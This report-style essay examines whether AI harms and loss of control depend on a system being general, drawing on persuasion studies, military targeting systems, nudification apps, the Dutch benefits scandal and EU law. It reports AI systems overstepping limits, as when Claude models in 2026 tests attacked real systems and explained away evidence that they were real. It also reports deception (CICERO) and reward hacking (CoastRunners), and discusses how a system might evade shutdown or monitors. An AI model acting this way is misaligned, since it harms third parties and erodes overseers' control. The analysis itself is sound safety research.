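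Size helped a little, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points to a model's effect. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 24 models, found that further increases in size helped less and less for single written messages.

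The researchers then tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned open Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this fine-tuning made no detectable difference. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This added 2.3 points on average. It raised Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

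Kobi Hackenburg concluded that very small models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). That is a generous reading, because fine-tuning the small model itself had no measurable effect. The reward model that did help was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so a large general model was choosing the small model's responses. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also well ahead, at 11.8 points. The small model, Llama 3.1-8B, is itself a general model, though a weak one, so the experiment did not test a narrow system. It shows that a specialised add-on can lift a weak general model to the level of a stronger one, as NVIDIA's method did in competitive programming.

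The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than anything else. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They were also less accurate, with the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o falling from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

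### AI against expert persuaders

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared leading general models with human debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
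| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years.

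The AI's advantage came mostly from the quantity of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). To have this advantage, a system needs something relevant to say on any subject the other person raises, which doesn't take deep understanding but is hard without broad knowledge.

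These effects were measured in paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations disappeared after about four and a half months. Serious political harm would therefore depend on someone getting large numbers of people into long conversations, perhaps repeatedly. People are trying to use models for influence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

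### Weapons that recognise and follow a target

Weapons offer clearer examples of dangerous narrow systems. A target-recognition program learns from labelled images to draw boxes around objects and classify them, for instance as "truck" or "person", and it doesn't need any information about why those objects are there.

Terminal guidance steers a weapon during the last part of its flight. On current Ukrainian attack drones, the operator selects a target in the video and the onboard software flies the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the video link (Anthropic, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, 2026). The software finds the target in each new frame and adjusts course to meet it. A weapon can be deadly while being far narrower than AlphaZero. Heat-seeking missiles, for example, have homed in on aircraft since the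 1950s without any AI.

Specialised systems can also be deadly without being very accurate. The Pentagon's Project Maven began using computer vision in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Air Force Times reported that, according to Pentagon data from 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

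*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a correct detection that may have led to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who were killed, were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his account. If his account is true, the detection was still correct, but the software could not determine whether the people in the vehicle were fighters, and the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid.

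Israel's Lavender system, which produces lists of suspected militants for a person to approve, raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some soldiers had 20 seconds to check each target on a list of 37,000. Responsible Statecraft puts the system's false-positive rate at 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and 20 seconds is hardly enough time to discover such a mistake. Asaro, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, points out that such systems automate the choice of targets but fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

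### General models that do a specialist's work

Anthropic tested whether general models can do work that used to require intelligence analysts and weapons engineers. In one test, the models had to work out where 6,000 outdoor photographs were taken, without searching the web. In another, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and had 12 launches to improve the software.

| Model | Median error in locating a photograph | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits across all nine settings |
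|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |

In an earlier study that used different images, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations, had a median error of 151 km. The models were also fast. In a test of linking social media accounts to the people behind them, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to work through material that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read.

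Stronger general models mostly did better, but the ranking changed with the task. The Mythos models were best at photographs, while Opus 5 was best at guidance software, partly because it built a small simulation to test its code before using a launch. None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys.

All the drone tests were simulations, and Anthropic did not measure how much the models would help a real weapons developer, who would still need parts and a place to test them. But the guidance software a model writes is itself a narrow system, so a general model can add to the number of dangerous narrow systems, as Righetti and colleagues fear will happen in biology.

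### Maven and the Minab school strike

By 2026 neither "narrow" nor "general" fitted Maven. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and lets staff plan a strike in one program. It has a specialised use, and some of its parts are narrow vision systems, but it also contains Claude, a general-purpose model.

Accounts differ on what Claude did there. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military also used it to identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

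American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, 28 February, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and attributed them to an American strike, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

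The early reports attributed the error to people. Albergotti's sources said that the site was probably on a list of targets compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Just Security reported that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the error to outdated target records, and that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the source. But according to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

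Later reports give the software a larger role. In July, CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI.

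Most of these accounts could be true together. A program that draws on an out-of-date database can recommend a school as a target, and people who are in a hurry or trust the program may approve the recommendation. In none of the accounts did the AI misread an image or invent a fact. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school. On present evidence, the most likely causes are bad records, speed and reliance on the program, and high ability matters only because it made the speed possible. The Pentagon could still publish findings that change this conclusion.

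### Nudification apps

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. DeepNude, which appeared in June 2019, was very narrow. Its creator had trained it on about 10,000 pictures of naked women, so it produced a woman's body even when the photograph showed a man. The creator withdrew it within days, but copies spread. Many later apps adapt freely available image generators. The app marks the clothed part of the picture, and the generator replaces it with a plausible naked body.

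People could make fake nudes with photo-editing software long before 2019, but it took skill and time. AI apps do it in seconds from one ordinary photograph, which most people have online. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites offering this service. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The victims are often schoolgirls. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, boys used an app in 2023 to make fake nudes of more than 20 girls.

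The harm here comes from deployment. It doesn't depend on anyone relying on the output, because a fake picture can humiliate someone even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

General systems can also cause this harm. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X got its general chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. A general model that can edit pictures can usually do this unless its developer prevents it, so apps made for undressing people differ from it in their purpose. The EU has since banned these apps.

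### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to decide which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model learnt from earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who was not told why the score was high.

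The authority's response to errors caused most of the harm. If a parent had made even a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the childcare costs, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from paying in affordable instalments.

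A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the state has since recognised more. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

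The risk model was only one cause of this. Many families came under suspicion because investigators treated all the clients of one childcare agency as possible fraudsters. Parliament had passed strict rules, and until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the harsh way officials applied them. But the model directed suspicion at foreigners, and officials who didn't know the reason for a score had little basis for questioning it. No capability test would have marked this system as dangerous, because it could only rank forms.

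### Why incident counts don't settle the question

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaked personal data. That total does not separate specialised systems from general ones, so it does not show how often each kind causes harm.

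Counts of incidents caused by specialised and general systems would be hard to compare without knowing how much people use each kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialised systems caused 600 incidents in 600 billion uses over a year, and general systems caused 400 in 40 billion. Specialised systems would have caused more incidents in total, but general systems would have caused ten times as many per use. There is also no natural unit of use, since one use might be a fraud score that takes a millisecond or a conversation that lasts an hour.

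Counts also ignore the scale of the harm, since a single entry could cover one bad answer from a chatbot or a scandal that ruined thousands of families. Journalists are more likely to notice a strange reply from a famous chatbot than a biased score that its victims never see, which probably makes specialised systems look safer than they are. Whoever does the counting would also have to decide whether the Minab strike belongs under specialised systems, general systems or neither.

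### Are these harms limited?

One view is that narrow systems cause mainly familiar and limited harms, such as discrimination, harassment and mistakes in war. A narrow system does one thing, its operators can switch it off, and laws on privacy, discrimination and armed conflict already apply to it. Grey and Segerie call harm "catastrophic" only if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and the cases above all fall far short of that.

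Transformer disagrees, and expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. The cases here only partly support that prediction. The Dutch risk model and the early Maven software were not superhuman at anything important. They did harm because institutions let them influence many serious decisions.

That suggests a better objection to the idea of a limit, which is that people can use a narrow system any number of times, even though what it can do is limited. If one in every 1,000 target records were out of date in the way Minab's was, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 such mistakes, and a campaign twice as large would include twice as many with the same software. An organisation can keep the total down by checking each decision properly, but a faster system makes that harder. O'Connor quotes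 former officials who say that the AI systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, while the people may have been unable to keep up.

Military use also weakens the argument that existing law and an off switch will contain the damage. A court can order a tax authority to stop using a system, but an army at war has strong reasons to keep using one, and outsiders may not learn what went wrong for years. Shoker and Dorsey report that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. Nobody has shown how many of these deaths AI contributed to, or how many people would have died in a slower campaign without it.

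Shoker and Dorsey want states to test the whole system before they use it: the model, its data, the people who approve its output and the pace at which those people have to work. Such a test would be much more informative about accidents of this kind than counting the other tasks the software can do.

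## Does losing control of an AI system require it to be general?

The Dutch tax authority could have switched off its risk model at any time, but people who lose control of an AI system no longer have that option. The distinction between narrow and general systems has more defenders for loss of control than for misuse or accidents. Even Transformer, which argues that AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous, makes an exception for loss of control.

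### What escaping correction takes

Suppose an operator decides to switch off a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. To stay on, the system would need to understand, at least, that it is a program running on particular computers and that certain people can stop it. It would have to predict what those people will do and find a way around it, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its activity or talking someone out of the decision. It would also need computing power, and probably money to pay for it. Each time people tried something new, it would need a new response.

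A chess program plans against an opponent better than any person can, but only in chess. Switching the program off would prevent it from winning, but its inputs don't represent the off switch and none of its possible outputs could affect the switch. Making the program ten times stronger would improve its chess without changing either of these limits.

A general system might resist shutdown because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect self-preservation to emerge for this reason even if nobody trains a system to preserve itself. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a general system with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, so no single off switch would work. Sienicki and Sienicki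 (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that resources and continued operation can help a system achieve other goals, but point out that this depends on the system and its constraints, and doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power.

Part of this argument is true by definition. If losing control means that a system outwits people in any field they try to use against it, only a general system could qualify. A more informative question is whether people have ever been unable to stop a narrow system in time.

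### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drew the argument as three overlapping circles for autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the area where all three overlap. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, uses the same diagram. Most of the examples below come from the Consensus or from "Engineering the future", the chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead of AGI.

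| Example | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car that outperforms every human driver (hypothetical) | High | Low | High |
| "Oracle" that answers questions but takes no action | Low | High | High |
| Unreliable general agent | High | High | Low |
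| AGI | High | High | High |

According to the Consensus, the self-driving car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because of its low generality. Keep the Future Human warns that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risks and will take major effort to manage. These statements are compatible because the warning covers every kind of harm, and a car can kill a pedestrian even though its manufacturer can still recall it.

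The claim about the car is probably right if the car can only drive. But a car that drives better than every human may not be that narrow, because it would have to understand a police officer's gestures and a handwritten detour sign. In 2024, Waymo tested a driving model built on Gemini, Google's general model. That model had a narrow use, but the network behind it had learnt about much more than driving.

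The diagram suggests that developers can make a system safer by reducing any one of the three properties, but it doesn't show which reduction would help most. Three well-known proposals differ in which properties they would reduce.

### Drexler's separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that superhuman AI need not be a single system. People usually want particular results, such as a translation or a chip design. A separate AI service could produce each result within a fixed budget and deadline, then stop. Other services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do everything an AGI could, without any one system having long-term goals.

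Drexler also thought this arrangement would make AI easier to check. One service could look for faults in another's work, and developers could make collusion difficult by building the two differently and giving them different tasks.

Developers have mostly built general models instead of the separate services Drexler proposed. In programming and mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones within about a year, and one model now does many of the jobs those services would have done. The more serious objection is that something has to decide which service to use next and what to do with the result. The work is slow if a person decides, but if a program does, the program and its services together start to look like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

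### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a general AI without autonomy, which they call "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate theories to explain observations, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Its inference machine would then estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. The system would have no lasting goals and would only report probabilities.

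Bengio et al. divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI they propose would have no goal-directedness and very few affordances. Their list doesn't include generality as a separate item, as Aguirre's diagram does. They treat a narrow system as one whose intelligence covers a small range, and think some narrow agents might be safe enough to use, though not risk-free.

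Scientist AI could also check actions that other AI systems propose. For illustration, suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 10% chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it no chance. Ordinary training might produce a system that relies on only one of the theories, and if that were the second, the system would approve the action. Scientist AI would average the two and estimate a 5% risk, so an operator who accepted at most 1% would block the action.

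Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the best objection, which is that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, do it, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop automatically, and the resulting agent would know everything Scientist AI knows. They suggest having another copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, but someone who stole the system could leave out the screening. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

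It is also uncertain whether Scientist AI would work. Its safety argument relies on training getting close to a unique correct answer. When Bengio and colleagues proposed the system, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in specialised fields and with small networks.

### Microsoft's superintelligence for particular fields

Microsoft proposes limiting generality. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which would tend to be specific to a field such as medicine and have limited autonomy. This approach is appealing because much of what people hope to get from AI lies in particular fields. Keep the Future Human similarly argues that better nuclear physics requires good tools for existing physicists rather than an artificial physicist.

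MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis, is narrow only in its use. In June 2025, Microsoft reported that it had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of hard cases from a medical journal. Practising doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books. MAI-DxO instructs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who question one another. It got its best result with OpenAI's o3, a general model, and anyone who removed Microsoft's instructions could use o3 for other tasks.

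Microsoft could instead train a medical system from scratch on medical data alone. That system might really be narrow, but there is little evidence that it would perform as well at diagnosis.

### Narrow systems that did something else

Narrow systems often do things their developers didn't want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score. The program learned to skip the race and drive in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. It exploited a flaw in the game, but it could only steer the boat, and closing the game would have stopped it.

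Some narrow systems go beyond the boundary their designers had in mind. Krakovna describes an experiment in which a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, on a configurable board. The program tried many designs and kept the ones that worked best. It ended up with a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. The program had no model of radios or computers, and if someone had moved the computers away, the circuit could not have prevented the move or compensated for it.

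The closest thing to a counterexample is the Morris worm, a program with no AI in it. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in November 1988, and it copied itself from one computer to another. A design mistake made it spread much more aggressively than he had intended. It disrupted an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and he could not call it back. Morris had lost control of a very narrow program. But programmers at several universities took it apart and distributed fixes within days, and the program could not respond.

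A narrow system can also deceive people. Meta's CICERO (2022) plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. Meta had tried to make it largely honest by having a planning program choose the moves and a language model write messages to match them. But *AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. CICERO promised to protect England and, once England believed it, told Germany that they were ready to attack.

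CICERO's language model had learnt from general text before Meta trained it on Diplomacy, so its training data were broader than its range of tasks. Its deception was still limited to territory on the game's map, such as the North Sea, and it had no plan concerning the engineers who could switch it off. To act on such a plan, a system would have to connect deception with knowledge of computers, people and itself.

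### General models that left their tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which the model had to retrieve information from a practice target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 got past several everyday obstacles that had little to do with hacking, such as registering an account, and then published harmful software that real machines installed.

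Anthropic attributes the incident to recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm, and they explained away evidence that the systems were real. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

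Two of the other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model eventually realised that it was attacking a real system and stopped immediately. It may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These incidents fall well short of a model escaping from human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between copies of a model. But people can stop a model only if they notice what it is doing, and Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions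 as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious, so such incidents seem rare, though many of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system. A configuration mistake was not always to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after AISI, the UK government institute, deliberately gave it access.

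Mythos 5's broad abilities helped it get past obstacles that would have stopped a program that could only hack. But breadth can also help a system stop. The research model could work out that it had left the exercise, which Mayhem, the specialised hacking system from 2016, could not have done. Narrow systems are more prone to recklessness. The CoastRunners program, for example, could take account of only its score.

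Models with similar abilities also behaved differently. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three are general models, and Anthropic gave them the same freedom to act, so neither generality nor autonomy explains the difference. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real case.

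### A narrow system that builds general ones

Imagine a system that does only AI research. It can't translate a letter or diagnose an illness, but it designs training methods, runs experiments and keeps whatever works. This system is narrow, but it might create a general AI. People could lose control of that AI even if the research system never resisted anyone, did exactly the job they gave it and showed no faults when inspected.

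Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a modest real example. It improves computer programs whose results a machine can score, and one of its improvements reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a general model doing a narrow job slightly sped up the training of general models.

This seems to be the best objection to relying on narrowness for safety, but it has two weaknesses. Someone still has to approve and pay for a large training run, unless they have delegated that decision too. And the systems that do AI research today are general language models, probably because research involves reading papers, programming, statistics and judging which ideas are worth trying. It might not be possible to build a narrow system that is expert at all of this.

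How hard a system is to control also depends on the field it is skilled in. A system that knows only Go is no harder to control at superhuman strength than at beginner strength. Skill in computer security or AI development can make a system harder to control, because people control AI systems partly through their own skills in those fields.

### Services that add up to an agent

Several narrow systems can together do something that none could do alone. On 6 May 2010, American share prices crashed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another. None of the programs was general, and nobody intended the crash. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped end it. The trading programs could not get around the pause, but a group of more capable systems might. Bengio and colleagues warn that even narrow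 agents could collude.

Keep the Future Human suggests that people could stay safe by building a powerful system from parts that are nowhere near AGI and monitoring how the parts work together. That might work for a few parts, but while ten parts have only 45 pairs that could exchange messages, 100 parts have 4,950. A central planner could reduce these to 100 connections, one for each part, but it would need to understand every field well enough to assign the work. The planner would then be a general agent, much like the agents that already operate specialised biological models.

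People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They describe institutions gradually delegating so much authority to AI that people can no longer take it back. Narrow systems could contribute to this too. For example, a country might be unable to switch off the software that runs its power grid because nobody remembers how to run the grid without it.

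Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they think controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. They also expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they are right, how an institution is designed matters more than whether its AI is narrow or general. But the delays in discovering the 2026 incidents suggest that even a leading AI company can struggle to supervise its own tests.

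### The pull towards agents

Proposals to build tools rather than agents also have to work when competitors can build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that agents will outcompete tools. An agent is faster because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step, and it can become more capable because it can choose which information to collect and which calculations to run.

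Requiring human approval could make an agent much slower. In a made-up example, a task has 1,000 steps and the agent takes one second on each. It would finish in about 17 minutes on its own, but in about 17 hours if a person spent a minute approving every step. A company could have people approve only the riskiest steps, but then it would need a reliable way to identify them.

Events since 2016 largely support Gwern, as the leading AI companies now sell agents. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. There is some pressure against autonomy, because agents make mistakes and attackers can hijack them. The Singapore Consensus calls reliability and security leading obstacles to the adoption of agents. But that pressure should weaken as agents improve.

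Gwern's argument is a problem mainly for Scientist AI and other proposals that limit autonomy. It is less of a problem for narrow systems, because they can also be agents. A self-driving car, for example, is narrow but competes well because nobody has to approve each turn of the wheel.

### Does autonomy or generality predict loss of control?

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only on request | AlphaFold: no known loss of control | Chatbot: cannot act alone, but a user can turn it into an agent |
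| Acts by itself | Morris's program and the trading programs: people lost control for minutes or days, then regained it | Claude models in the 2026 tests: broke into real systems, but people could stop them once they noticed |

Autonomy predicts better than generality whether a system will do something that nobody approved. All the real incidents in the table involved systems that could take many steps without human approval. Generality matters more when people try to stop a system. The programmers who stopped Morris's program and the futures market that paused trading in 2010 had an easier job because the programs could not work around these measures. The Claude models could adapt to obstacles, but as far as Anthropic could tell, they were not trying to avoid being stopped. So no real case yet shows how much harder it would be to regain control of a general system that resisted.

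As with hacking skill, the label "general" doesn't distinguish today's leading models from one another. Their autonomy varies widely with the access operators give them and how long they run unsupervised. But an operator can change a model's autonomy in an afternoon by connecting it to the internet or running it in a loop. A model's broad knowledge is much harder to remove, so generality is the better guide to what could go wrong over a system's lifetime.

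Generality is only an approximate measure of a system's ability to escape correction. A system that understood only computer security, AI development and how to run data centres would fail most tests of generality, yet it might know enough to get past many of its operators' controls. To find out whether people could lose control of a system, evaluators should test those skills directly.

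## Which dangerous systems do laws based on generality catch and miss?

Nobody can test every AI system for dangerous skills, so lawmakers need a simpler way to decide which systems deserve attention. Several have chosen generality, usually together with the computing power used in training. Such a rule amounts to a prediction that the systems it covers are more dangerous than the rest, and applying the rule to real systems is one way to check that prediction.

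### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

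Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have more demanding duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the group.

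The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", so no narrow system poses systemic risk under the Act, whatever it could do in practice.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the definition and the threshold. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text dated 30 July from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both unchanged. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

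A developer still has to work out whether its model has "significant generality". The European Commission considered it impossible to list all the abilities that would qualify, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

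A model that meets the rule of thumb but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model that can do many different things may be. Models that only play chess or predict the weather are out of scope however much computing power they took to train. In hard cases, a company therefore still has to judge how broad its model's abilities are, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

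The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission says it raised this tenfold because the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits, which built them only for research. That is a sensible reason to reduce those developers' paperwork, but it is unrelated to how dangerous their models are.

### How the EU covers specialised systems

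The AI Act has separate rules based on a system's purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems count as high-risk if people use them in certain fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

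The amendment also banned nudification, with effect from 2 December 2026. Nobody may put a system on the EU market that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, if either of two conditions holds:

- The system is intended for this purpose.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

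The test does not depend on how general a system is. Its first condition covers an app made for undressing people, and its second can cover a general chatbot such as Grok. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still allows developers to build the underlying technical ability, as long as they add safeguards such as filters or training the model to refuse.

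The next table shows how both sets of rules would apply to systems from earlier in the report if each system were on the EU market today and all the postponed duties were in force.

| System | Rules for general-purpose models | Rules for particular uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Covered, almost certainly with systemic risk | Depends on the customer |
| Grok | Covered | Banned if it can undress people and lacks adequate safeguards |
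| Single-purpose nudification app | App itself not covered | Banned |
| Dutch childcare-benefits model | Not covered | Probably high-risk |
| Maven | Covers Claude, one of its parts, but not the whole system | Exempt if the use is exclusively military |
| Specialised biological models | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |

The rules for particular uses fill many of the gaps in laws based on generality, but only for harms that lawmakers already know about. DeepNude appeared in June 2019, and the ban took effect seven and a half years later. The delay harmed victims, and a similar delay after someone had used AI to create a dangerous pathogen could do far more harm.

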